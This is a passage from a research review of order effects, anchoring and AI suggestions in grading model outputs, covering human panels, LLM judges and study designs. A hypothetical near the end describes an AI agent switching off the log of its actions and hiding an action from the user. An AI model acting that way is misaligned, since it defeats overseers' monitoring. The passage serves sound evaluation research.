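None of these experiments had specialists grade long answers or agent transcripts in different random orders, so they don't show how large an order effect would be in that work or which direction it would go. That work differs from the tasks in these experiments in at least four ways.

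| | Labelling and rating experiments | Frontier grading |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Mostly online workers | Often specialists, such as physicians |
| Length of item | A sentence, a tweet or a short clip | Up to a long report or transcript |
| Criteria | Often a short definition | Often a detailed rubric |
| Stakes | One label among thousands | Sometimes a published result or a risk decision |

Expertise may reduce anchoring without removing it. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) cites earlier studies in which specialists were also anchored, though less than the participants in the first anchoring experiments. Mathur and colleagues named order effects among expert annotators as a question for future research. In their translation data, the most careless workers showed by far the strongest assimilation, but this does not show how expertise affects it, since careful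 workers are not necessarily specialists.

Longer items put more time between one score and the next. In GDPval, where one comparison takes over an hour on average, a grader's memory of the previous item may have weakened by the time they reach a verdict. The German interviewers showed about half the usual contrast effect after an hour's gap. Order effects can also occur within a long item, and experiments with single sentences cannot detect these.

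Clear criteria help raters agree, but order can still influence their ratings. The workers who rated translations had a slider and almost no guidance. In the experiment by Kern and colleagues, people labelling tweets could open definitions and examples at any time, but their answers still varied with the arrangement of the questions. A rubric with 30 narrow criteria leaves less to interpretation than the word "offensive", so the effect on each criterion might be smaller.

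Higher stakes could strengthen or weaken order effects and anchoring, as they could in candidate screening. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, the trial with doctoral students and graduates, is closer to specialist grading than most labelling tasks are, but each participant reviewed only one paper, so it could not detect order effects between items.

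## Experiments with AI suggestions and automated graders

An AI model can suggest a score before a human grader has chosen one, comment on a score the grader has already given, or do part of the grading itself. Each gives the grader new information, which could become a new anchor even if it is meant to weaken an existing one. Some of BiasEye's users, for example, changed scores to fit predictions they did not understand. An organisation could avoid this by using only automated graders, but that helps only if those graders are free of order effects themselves.

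### Labels that follow the suggestion

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested what happens when people review a model's labels instead of starting from a blank form. In a preregistered experiment, they collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 online workers. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

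A control group worked without help, while other groups saw GPT-4's labels as plain suggestions, as suggestions marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted in the form. The control group's majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed, compared with 81% to 87% in the groups that saw them. All five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels in the control group and 38% when the form highlighted them in advance.

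Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggested labels, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain the difference. Workers with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often as the control group.

The experiment does not show that the labels got worse, because the control group consisted of the same kind of online workers, who may have missed themes that GPT-4 noticed. But the suggestions could change a study's conclusions. The label for people who based their vaccine decision on data applied to 4 excerpts in the control group and 19 in the group with plain suggestions.

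The suggestions also made the model appear more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with the F1 measure, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found, and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1, an open model, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

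A small example shows why this is circular. Suppose two models give yes-or-no labels to 100 excerpts, and model X agrees with unassisted annotators on 70 and model Y on 60. New annotators then review Y's labels and accept Y's answer on 20 of the 40 excerpts where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. If X's mistakes are unrelated to Y's, X matched the old labels on 14 of those 20 excerpts but matches the new ones on only 6.

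| | Agreement with unassisted labels | Agreement with labels from people who reviewed Y's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 62% |
| Model Y | 60% | 80% |

The weaker model now ranks first, although neither model has changed. An automated grader can benefit in the same way. If specialists check its scores by reading them and correcting the ones they dislike, they will agree with the grader more closely than if they had scored the answers independently.

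### A biased hiring recommender

People who follow a suggestion can also adopt its bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations, in 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Names and student association memberships signalled whether a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The researchers had other people rate the work histories beforehand and used those with similar ratings, so that candidates of different races were about equally qualified.

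The recommendations came from simulated AI systems. Some recommended White and non-White candidates equally, some had a moderate bias based on tests of real models, and the most extreme recommended only one group for a given job. Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When a system favoured one group, participants did too, up to about 90% of the time, whether or not the bias matched common stereotypes about race and job status.

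Because the candidates were about equally qualified, participants who followed the recommender gave up little quality in any single choice. The experiment shows that human review did not remove a strong bias when reviewers had little reason in the résumés to disagree with the recommender, as happens with borderline cases in any selection process. It does not show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate on a recommender's advice.

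One intervention, a test of participants' unconscious associations taken before the screening, made them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotypes. The test measured the participants' own associations, so this result is not evidence that a warning about the AI would work.

### When following advice is reasonable

Someone who moves towards a suggestion is not necessarily biased. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) makes this objection to an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that their AI adviser was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that supported this, but in the second version of the main task it was about 60% accurate. Workers with the adviser did worse than unaided workers on the cases it got wrong, which Rastogi and colleagues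 attributed to anchoring.

Collins replies that it makes sense to follow an adviser that you have good reason to think is 85% accurate. Suppose a worker is right 70% of the time, there are only two possible answers, and the worker's errors are unrelated to the AI's. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right:

chance that the AI is right = (0.85 × 0.30) / (0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70) ≈ 0.71

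The worker should switch to the AI's answer. With the adviser's true accuracy of 60%, the same calculation gives 0.39, and the worker should not switch. The workers' mistake came from what the researchers had told them. Collins also points out that workers with the adviser did better than unaided workers on the cases the adviser got right, so overall the advice made little difference.

Collins thinks people ignore good advice more often than they follow bad advice, and cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

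To separate sound reliance from anchoring, an experimenter would have to vary how informative the suggestions are and tell participants the truth about it. One group could receive numbers that they know are random, as with Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, so any movement towards those numbers would be anchoring. Other groups could receive advice with an accurately stated error rate. The experimenter could then compare how far they move with how far they should move, using a calculation like the one above. The experimenter would also need to count the cases where the advice helped, because even the best policy for using imperfect advice sometimes leads to mistakes.

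Neither of the two large experiments fully meets this standard. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent measure of whether GPT-4's labels were right. In the hiring experiment, the recommender's racial preference carried no information about quality, but participants could reasonably have assumed that it did. However, Wilson and colleagues report that under some conditions the recommendations also influenced people who considered them poor or unimportant, which is harder to explain as sound reliance.

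Following an AI model's suggestions can make each grader more accurate but the panel less accurate. Suppose each of five graders is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. The majority will then be right about 84% of the time. If all five instead adopt the answer of an AI model that is right 80% of the time, each grader's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the panel's falls from 84% to 80%. Their perfect agreement would make the panel look reliable, even though all five votes came from the same model. If the model under evaluation came from the same family as the adviser, the panel would also no longer provide an independent check.

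### Three moments for help

An organisation can reduce this problem by choosing when the help arrives.

| When the AI helps | What could act as an anchor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first score | The AI's suggestion | Labels moved strongly towards GPT-4's suggestions |
| After a committed score | The grader's own first score | Business students accepted the advice in about a third of cases |
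| Only in applying criteria that people wrote | The examples people read while writing the criteria | A prototype without a reported user test |

In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2022) asked 257 business students in South Korea to estimate the credit ratings of 30 companies on a 20-step scale, in three sessions over about two months. The students first made their own estimate, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. They did so in 2,520 of 7,710 cases (33%).

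Each additional step between the student's estimate and the AI's raised the chance of a revision by about 7 percentage points. But students who revised moved a smaller share of the way towards the AI's estimate when the gap was large. They were still anchored to their first estimate, which hurt their accuracy because the AI was more accurate than they were. Ratings that ended up closer to the AI's advice also tended to be closer to the rating on record. This last result is a correlation, since students chose how far to follow the advice.

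Some students also saw the company's rating from the previous year before making their first estimate. They accepted the AI's advice in 30% of cases, compared with 36% for the other students. An earlier score in the file may therefore lead graders to give less weight to the AI's advice as well as to their own reading.

All the students made an estimate before seeing the advice, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing it first would have helped or hurt them. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see the same advice before or after their first score. Rastogi and colleagues instead varied how long people had to consider advice already on the screen. According to Collins, people with 25 seconds disagreed with wrong advice more often than people with 10 seconds, but the difference was barely significant. In the second experiment, the conditions that made people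 less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice. Extra time may therefore make people rely less on advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

Regardless of these results, a committed first score gives the organisation a record of what each grader thought before the AI had any influence. The organisation can use these scores to measure how far the advice moved people and to evaluate the model or the automated grader without the circularity in the example above.

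For the third option, *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes that people decide what a good answer must contain and the AI only looks for it. An expert reads some answers, highlights passages or writes notes, and turns them into short criteria called nuggets. In Dietz's example about avocados, the expert notes that their popularity has led to a rise in crime in Mexico. The AI rewords the note as a question it can check against any answer. The expert can edit the wording and decides whether the point is essential, desirable or something to avoid. The AI then searches all the answers for matches and quotes the passages it finds.

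Experts never have to accept or reject an AI's verdict before forming an opinion. They also make fewer judgements in a row, because they write the criteria once for each question instead of scoring every answer. They may still anchor on the first answers they read while writing the criteria, so Dietz recommends showing the answers in random order and hiding the system names.

Two steps could let other biases back in. While drafting a criterion, the expert can see which answers it would match and might adjust the wording until a favoured answer passes. At the end, the expert compares the ranking of systems with their own impression and can change the weights if they differ. This check can reveal a badly worded criterion, but it can also make the ranking conform to an impression formed under an order effect. Dietz does not report a user test, so the benefit over ordinary review is still a prediction.

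### Earlier scores in an automated grader's context

The language model in an automated grader usually stays the same during grading, so one item can affect the next only through the model's context, meaning everything it receives with a request. If the software sends each item in a separate request, the grader has no previous candidate to compare with, no previous score to adjust from and no fatigue. This rules out contrast and assimilation between items. It also rules out calibration drift, unless the provider changes the model during the evaluation.

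The protection disappears if the context includes earlier scores, which can happen when a program requests revisions of an answer until a grader accepts it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an earlier score that the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark.

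Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition than when they saw only the text. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores dropped by an average of 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B's scores dropped by only 0.03 points. Averaged over the models, the effect was 0.34 points for factual answers and 0.05 for code reviews.

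When Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at selected models and tasks, adding the earlier score changed the grades markedly, but its exact value made little further difference. In wheel-of-fortune anchoring, by contrast, a higher number leads to higher estimates. The models may have responded mainly to the information that an earlier grader had rejected the text. That could be a sensible inference, since nobody had told them that the score was random, but it still means that the second grade is not independent of the first. Neither a warning to disregard the earlier score nor an instruction to reason step by step reduced the overall effect.

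A fixed anchor can also be useful. The 2026 study *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* gives the grader one scored example before it grades four competing answers to a question. Because the example is the same for all four answers, they share the same starting point.

### Order within a single request

A grader that chooses the better of two answers needs both in the same request, so one must come first. Starting fresh for each pair therefore does not reduce position bias within the pair.

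Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, measured this bias in three models that return choices, scores and probabilities without any written reasoning. Altogether they collected 702,000 judgements of 9,000 items. For the pairs, they varied the position of the texts separately from their labels, A and B, and calculated

advantage of first position = (p₁ + p₂ − p₃ − p₄) / 2

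Each p is the probability that the model chooses a particular text. That text comes first in p₁ and p₂, once with each label, and second in p₃ and p₄. The table gives the results in percentage points, and negative values mean the second position had the advantage.

| Task | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funnier text | −2.3 | 0.0 | +4.6 |
| More helpful answer | −2.3 | −0.1 | −4.4 |
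| Better summary | −6.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

No single correction would work for all three models, or even for Perplexity Decider on different tasks. Clef Flash favoured label A by 8.6 points on humour and label B by 8.2 points on summaries, although it seems unbiased overall. In ordinary use, the first text is usually labelled A, so a label bias would look just like a position bias.

Agrawal and Mamidi also found that a consistent grader can be easy to sway. Perplexity Decider almost never changed its choice when given the same request again. But it changed its choice in 40% of the humour pairs when the researchers switched which text they falsely claimed 80% of readers preferred. Repeating an identical request to an automated grader reveals little about its biases, although repeating items can reveal drift in a human grader.

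These three models work differently from the conversational models that most evaluators use as graders. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) tested three conversational models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, on a choice between two business plans. All three models' answers changed somewhat when the plans swapped places. But the researchers used only one pair of plans, with 20 answers per order, so the test cannot show how often a swap would change the winner.

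An evaluator can present every pair of answers in both orders and average the results. If a grader gives an answer a 47% chance of winning when it appears first and a 53% chance when it appears second, the average is 50%, and the grader has no overall preference. The same precaution works for human voters, but a person who sees the pair again may remember their earlier choice.

When a grader compares several items at once, averaging over their orders does not remove the influence the items have on each other's evaluation. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, to choose between job candidates. One applicant for a nursing job had three years of experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, and another had the reverse. The researchers then added a third applicant with two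 and five years, who was worse than the first in both respects but had more patient care experience than the second. In most of the six occupations tested, adding such a candidate made both models more likely to choose the applicant who was better than the added one in both respects, even after averaging over all six possible orders. This resembles a contrast effect, and a warning in the prompt did not prevent it.

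### Several criteria at once

A rubric creates another sequence, because the grader may apply many criteria to the same answer. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines an ideal grader as one that gives the same verdict on a criterion regardless of which other criteria appear with it.

The order of items in a rubric often biases current automated graders. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) changed the order of the criteria in prompts for grading stories and summaries. In 58 of 60 combinations of grader and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's place in the list. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the order in which the possible scores are listed also affects the score.

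Camuffo and colleagues had four models rate one business venture on ten criteria, from 0 to 100. When the researchers changed the order of the criteria, the largest shift on any criterion was 4.5 points for GPT-5 and 12.3 for GPT-4o mini. When the models rated each criterion in a separate request, the largest shift was 9.6 points for GPT-5 and 15.3 for GPT-4o. GPT-5, the newer model, was steadier in both tests, but again the researchers tested only one text.

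Some of the dependence between criteria may be a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that AI graders' scores for different traits of the same essay still had an average correlation of 0.26 after a statistical adjustment, with individual graders ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. The correlation was lower for models than for people when both scored the same traits on the same sets of essays, although an initial comparison had suggested the opposite. Automated graders may therefore have a halo effect that is no worse than people's.

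The usual way to stop one verdict from influencing the next is to send each criterion to the grader in a separate request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method to avoid halo effects. But separate requests also prevent the grader from taking into account how the criteria fit together, and they do not always bring its scores closer to those of experts.

### How close automated graders come to experts

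*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared several grading methods with expert scores, using five models on four tasks. The simplest method put the whole rubric into one request. The table shows how far its scores were from the expert scores on average, as a share of the scoring scale.

| What the graders scored | GPT-4.1 | Range across five models |
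|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays by school students | 0.134 | 0.119–0.136 |
| Models' responses to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.098–0.146 |
| Answers to specialist biology questions | 0.120 | 0.120–0.263 |
| Records of AI agents trying to order DNA | 0.038 | 0.038–0.105 |

GPT-4.1's error was about a quarter of a point on the DNA task's 0-to-6 scale. Newer models have since replaced all five, so these figures indicate what the method could do with older graders.

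For GPT-4.1, checking each rubric item in a separate request increased the error from 0.120 to 0.144 on the biology questions and from 0.038 to 0.086 on the DNA task. For the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, separate requests reduced the biology error from 0.263 to 0.155. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with many criteria at once. An evaluator who separates the criteria to prevent a halo effect should therefore check that this does not make the scores less accurate.

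The cost comparison is with people who had no specialist training. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 essays in about five hours, at $300 per person. GPT-4.1 graded the same number in 10 seconds for $0.19, about 1,500 times cheaper, and its scores were slightly closer to the experts'. On the biology questions, three research assistants each took about four hours and cost $240, while GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost $0.16. GPT-4.1 was also more accurate on these questions, but the difference was not statistically significant in the most cautious analysis. Dev and colleagues did not estimate the saving over experts, and an organisation would still need some expert scores to check the automated grader.

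Those expert scores can also have order effects. The report notes that the order of the biology questions was not random for the research assistants or for the three biologists whose average score served as the reference judgement. Any drift the biologists shared would remain in that average and make a steadier automated grader look less accurate.

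## Whether the screening findings carry over to evaluation panels

The claim that order effects arise when specialists grade frontier models still rests more on argument than on measurement. Studies of interviewers, loan officers and annotators have repeatedly found that people who score items in sequence let earlier items influence later scores, and graders work in sequence too. The argument also assumes that nothing about grading removes this influence, but it is not yet known whether the conditions of grading remove it, weaken it or change its direction.

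Exam marking resembles model grading more closely than interviews do. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) analysed 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to English essays in a Chinese university entrance examination. The raters were qualified teachers with a scoring rubric. Software distributed the essays at random, and each rater gave an average of about 1,700 scores over five days.

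Raters' scores moved towards their own earlier scores, an assimilation effect. When four of a rater's previous nine scores were high, the next score was about 0.6 points higher on the 20-point scale (13% of a standard deviation) than when one was. The effect was smaller for raters who had marked more examinations and larger for those whose scores often differed from their colleagues'. Slow drift in leniency could explain part of this result, since a rater in a lenient phase gives many high scores in a row.

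Training and a rubric therefore did not prevent an order effect, but it ran in the opposite direction to the contrast in the German interviews. Zhao and colleagues cite research suggesting that assimilation is more likely when items seem alike, when judges are confident, and when they lack the energy or motivation to compare. By that reasoning, a physician grading the two-hundredth short answer of the week might assimilate, while an engineer who spends an hour comparing two designs might show contrast. This is a guess, so evaluators should not assume a direction when they look for order effects.

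### Six differences between the settings

The table compares screening with model grading. Apart from the arithmetic of averaging, every expectation about panels is an inference from other tasks.

| Feature | How panels differ from screening | Expected order effects on panels | Basis for the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence length | Often dozens or hundreds of outputs, against 3 to 12 interviews | Less influence from the previous item, more room for drift | Contrast faded during the German interviews |
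| Similarity of neighbours | Often several answers to the same request | Stronger, direction uncertain | Contrast was stronger between similar applicants |
| Precision of the rubric | Often narrow criteria | Weaker on clear cases, little change on borderline ones | Umpires were most affected on close calls |
| Independent judges | Often about three in both settings | Same error in each grader, less in the average if orders differ | Arithmetic |
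| Chance to revise | Seldom documented | Slightly weaker if graders can revise | Contrast survived revision in the German grant programme |
| Right answers | Sometimes available | Weaker if the grader has the answer at hand | A fixed standard leaves less need for comparison |

A precise rubric helps only where graders can apply it with confidence. *AMEL* found that earlier verdicts shifted AI graders' answers about twice as much on items they were unsure of as on items they always judged the same way. In the same study, five people sorted the items as clearly good, clearly bad or ambiguous. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.69 for meals but only 0.28 for whether code was ready for production. If technical outputs are generally this hard to classify, many will be borderline for human graders too.

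Order effects can occur even when there is a right answer, as Chen and colleagues found in umpires' calls. A grader who has the answer at hand is better placed to avoid them. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), graders compared each model's response with a reference answer that experts had checked, and they had to reach 80% agreement with experts on practice items before they could start.

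Participants in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* largely corrected their scores after the experimenter showed them the missing evidence. A grader influenced by an order effect gets no such cue, because the evidence in the file is already complete and nothing indicates which scores need another look.

Effects could be larger on panels than in interviews, mainly because of similarity, or smaller, mainly because the criteria are precise. Nobody has measured the net effect. The effects in the German interviews, around a tenth of a standard deviation for the previous candidate, are a reasonable starting point for planning a study but not an estimate for graders.

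### Mixed and blocked grading

How much an order effect matters depends on the order in which graders see the models' outputs. Suppose a grader scores 100 outputs from model A, which deserve a 7 on average, and 100 from model B, which deserve a 5, so the true difference is 2 points. Suppose also that there is a contrast effect, where each extra point of quality in one output lowers the next output's score by 0.2 points.

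If the organiser shuffles the outputs, both models' outputs follow ones that deserve a 6 on average. Contrast raises some scores and lowers others but affects both models alike, so it mostly adds noise to the difference between them. If the grader finishes all of A's outputs before starting B's, nearly every A output follows a 7 and nearly every B output follows a 5. Compared with the shuffled order, A loses 0.2 points and B gains 0.2, so the difference drops from 2 points to 1.6.

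| Order effect | Average difference, mixed at random | Average difference, all of A first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Contrast of 0.2 per point | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Assimilation of 0.2 per point | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Grader becomes 0.4 points more lenient, at a steady rate | 2.0 | 1.8 |

In the blocked design, the grader sees A's and B's outputs at different times, so drift and contrast are confounded with the model. No analysis of these scores alone could recover the true difference between A and B.

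Random mixing can still produce unlucky sequences when there are few outputs. A balanced Latin square avoids this by choosing the orders systematically. For four models, the orders ABCD, BDAC, CADB and DCBA put each model in each position once, and each model directly follows every other model once. Rotating the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) also balances the positions, so it would spread drift evenly. But B comes right after A in three of the four rotated orders, which would leave B exposed to contrast with A.

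Evaluators of frontier models have already used designs that guard against order effects. The graders in *Response drift across frontier large language models* did not know which model had written each response, graded in orders set by a balanced Latin square, and were told to stop after 60 evaluations per session. This design protects the comparison between models whether or not order affected the graders' judgments.

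The organiser also has to decide which rater grades which outputs. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated evaluations of translation systems using almost 140,000 ratings from professional translators. They calculated the probability that a repeat evaluation would rank systems the same way wherever the original had found a significant difference. For English to German, giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document roughly doubled this probability compared with distributing the translations freely. Grouping the translations this way stops a system from benefiting because a lenient rater happened to grade most of its translations.

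For model grading, this would mean giving one grader all the answers to a request. These answers are the most similar items the grader would see, so reading them in a row might strengthen an order effect. An organiser could spread them over the grader's session, although the grader would then have to reread the request each time.

Riley and colleagues measured whether rankings were repeatable, and they acknowledge that a more stable ranking could be further from the true one. If every repetition of an evaluation graded A before B, the results could agree perfectly and all contain the same bias.

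### Shared and independent orders

Three graders who read the outputs in the same order may all make the same error. Suppose the order effect on each score has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the graders react alike, the error in their average is also 0.3. With independent orders, it is

0.3 / √3 ≈ 0.17

or about 58% as large. A fourth or fifth grader would reduce it further with independent orders, but not with a shared one.

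In practice, graders differ in how strongly order affects them. Among the essay raters, the estimated strength of assimilation ranged from almost none to more than twice the average. Some of the order error would therefore cancel out across graders, but the part they have in common would remain.

High agreement does not show that the order was harmless. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* derives a formula for the correlation between two raters' underlying judgements of the same item. For two raters with equal order effects and equal consistency, and with the variance of true quality set to 1, it becomes

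correlation = (1 + sρ²) / (1 + ρ² + ω²)

Here ρ is the influence of the previous item's quality, ω² is the variance of the rater's other errors, and s is 1 if both raters have just seen the same item and 0 if they have not. If ρ is 0.3 and ω² is 0.5, the correlation between raters is 0.69 with the same previous item and 0.63 with different ones. It would be 0.67 without an order effect. Graders who share an order effect and an order can therefore agree more than graders who have no order effect, and an organiser who chose the design with the highest agreement would choose the worse one.

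Extra graders also cost money that could pay for grading more outputs. In the simulations by Riley and colleagues, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. This favours grading more outputs once each when the aim is to rank models. When the score of a single output matters, as with a transcript that might show dangerous behaviour, it is more useful to have several graders who see the outputs in independent orders.

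Statistical models can correct some differences between graders afterwards. *Rating the Raters* (2026) and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) use many-facet Rasch models, which estimate the quality of the items and the severity of the raters together. In the second paper, the logarithm of the odds of one score against the score below it is

log odds = quality − rater's severity − difficulty of the criterion − difficulty of the step

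A model that gives each rater one fixed severity can correct for a harsh rater, but not for one who becomes harsher or reacts to the previous output. The dynamic model adds a separate term for the previous output.

The model's developers applied it to ratings from 100 people who each smelled ten odours at home, in one of four balanced orders. On average, people became better at distinguishing the odours over the first eight or nine. The previous odour had a large estimated effect on some people's ratings, but even their 95% intervals included zero. Ten items are too few to identify which graders have an order effect, so a panel should not use such a model to single people out after one short session.

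### Anchoring on the previous model's rating

A panel that decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold makes a single decision, and its members probably know how an earlier panel rated the previous model. That rating is on the same scale and is for a closely related model, and anchors like this usually have a strong effect in experiments. The hypothesis is that the earlier rating pulls the new one closer to it than the evidence justifies.

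The nearest evidence comes from peer review. In *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020), 133 novice reviewers, mostly students, each assessed one machine learning paper. The researchers told a random subset that a similar conference had rejected the paper. Those reviewers gave scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). Because the researchers assigned the message at random, it cannot have reflected any difference in the papers' quality.

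*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) calls this bias well documented, but the trial included only novices, and senior specialists may resist it better. The two cases also differ because a rejection is a verdict on the same paper, while a rating of the previous model concerns a different system.

Earlier ratings can be legitimate evidence about a new model, because successive models from one developer often share data and methods. Suppose the earlier rating and the usual pace of progress imply a 20% chance that the new model is above the threshold, and the new test results are four times as likely if it is above the threshold as if it is not. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the panel should put the chance at 50%. A panel that says 30% has given the earlier rating too much weight, while one that says 80% has ignored it and started from even odds.

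Real panels do not know these numbers, so an outsider cannot tell from one decision whether the members anchored. But the reply has a limit, because if each panel adjusts too little, the errors accumulate over a series of models. Suppose five successive models deserve risk ratings of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the threshold is 7, and each panel moves only 60% of the way from the previous model's rating to the right one.

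| Model | Deserved rating | Panel's rating |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4.0 |
| Second | 5 | 4.6 |
| Third | 6 | 5.4 |
| Fourth | 7 | 6.4 |
| Fifth | 8 | 7.4 |

The panel recognises one model late that the threshold has been crossed, although every panel adjusted in the right direction. A panel could also make the opposite error, a contrast effect, if it vividly remembers a weak earlier model and so finds a moderate improvement alarming.

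Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that conference organisers could hide a paper's history until reviewers have formed an opinion. Similarly, members of a risk panel could write down what the new evidence alone implies, then learn the earlier rating and record a second judgement. The panel would still use the earlier rating, and later readers could see how far it moved each member. Complete concealment is unrealistic when developers publish their ratings, but writing down a first judgement at least makes members examine the new evidence separately.

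### What a preference model could learn from transcripts

BiasEye's inputs, such as class rank and number of awards, are crude measures of an applicant, but they plausibly explain much of how people score a résumé. A transcript of an AI agent's work also has features that are easy to measure, such as its length, the number of commands and errors, and whether the final tests passed, but these may not include the features that matter most to a safety reviewer.

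Suppose a grader reads 200 transcripts and gives two of them a 1, the lowest score, because the agent switched off a log that recorded its actions. Those two transcripts look like good work on every feature that can be counted. A preference model would predict a 4 for each and mark the grader's scores as inconsistent, so the grader's most important finding would appear on screen as a probable mistake.

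Adding a feature for disabled logs would help only if the model had examples to learn from. If it trained on 20 of the 200 transcripts, chosen at random, the chance that neither of the two bad ones was among them would be

(180 × 179) / (200 × 199) ≈ 81%

One BiasEye user made the same point, telling Liu and colleagues that the model could not learn about attributes missing from the chosen examples. Another doubted that it could understand his criteria for the section on other activities. That section mixed many kinds of achievement, and transcripts are even more varied.

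Even with enough examples, a weighted sum is a poor way to represent a veto. Strong grades can make up for a missing prize in a résumé, but in a safety review, efficient code does not make up for hiding an action from the user. To work as a veto, the model's penalty for hiding an action would have to outweigh everything else, and BiasEye's rescaling would then push all the ordinary transcripts close together at the top of the scale.

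An evaluator could use a language model to extract subtler features, such as whether the agent had permission for each step. But deciding that is much of the grader's job. The preference model would then combine the grader's habits with the language model's judgement, and the grader could not easily tell which had caused a mismatch.

Preference models might still have a narrower use. If one predicts a grader's scores well from length alone, that grader may be rewarding or punishing length, which the rubric probably does not mention. The organiser could discuss the pattern with the grader without flagging individual scores. Software that does flag scores could exempt those for which the grader has quoted a specific serious finding, so that a rare discovery is not treated as an error. Nobody has tested either idea with graders of model outputs.

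### A test with graders

An experiment could measure both the order effect and the remedies. Researchers would recruit specialists, have them grade the same outputs in separate random orders, and randomly assign each grader to one of four groups.

| Group | Help | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | Only the outputs and the rubric | – |
| Statistics | How each output compares with the whole set on simple facts | During scoring |
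| Preference model | Predictions from the grader's own scores | After a committed first score |
| Early AI advice | A suggested score, deliberately wrong for one output in four | Before the first score |

All four groups would get equal time for a second look, which separates the effect of each aid from that of rereading.

The researchers would place borderline outputs within the random orders. Half of the graders in each group would see a given borderline output directly after a strong output, and the other half would see it directly after a weak one. A reliable difference between the two halves' grades would be an order effect. A separate set of graders, each with a different order, would supply the reference judgements. Some outputs would also appear twice, early and late, to reveal drift.

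Testing organisations already plant items for a similar purpose. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes trend scoring, in which raters rescore a set of responses from an earlier occasion. Organisers may choose an equal number of responses from each score category so that the check covers the whole scale. If the new scores are lower, the raters have probably become stricter.

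Some of the suggestions given to the advice group should be wrong, because a study that used only correct ones could not detect harm from the advice. The experiments with GPT-4's labels showed that people who see an AI's suggestion first tend to follow it. The researchers should tell graders the true error rate, then compare how often graders accept right and wrong suggestions. Advice that reduces the order effect but makes graders accept more wrong scores would not be worth using.

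How many judgements would this take? Suppose researchers measure both the score and the previous output's quality in standard deviations, and estimate the slope β that links them. With n independent judgements and a small effect, the standard error of β is about 1/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, β must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. That gives

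n ≈ (2.8/β)² = 7.84/β²

An effect of 0.1, close to those in the German interviews, needs about 784 judgements.

Comparing two groups takes more. Each group has only half of the judgements, and the errors in both slopes add up, so the standard error of the difference is 2/√n. Detecting a difference of 0.1 needs

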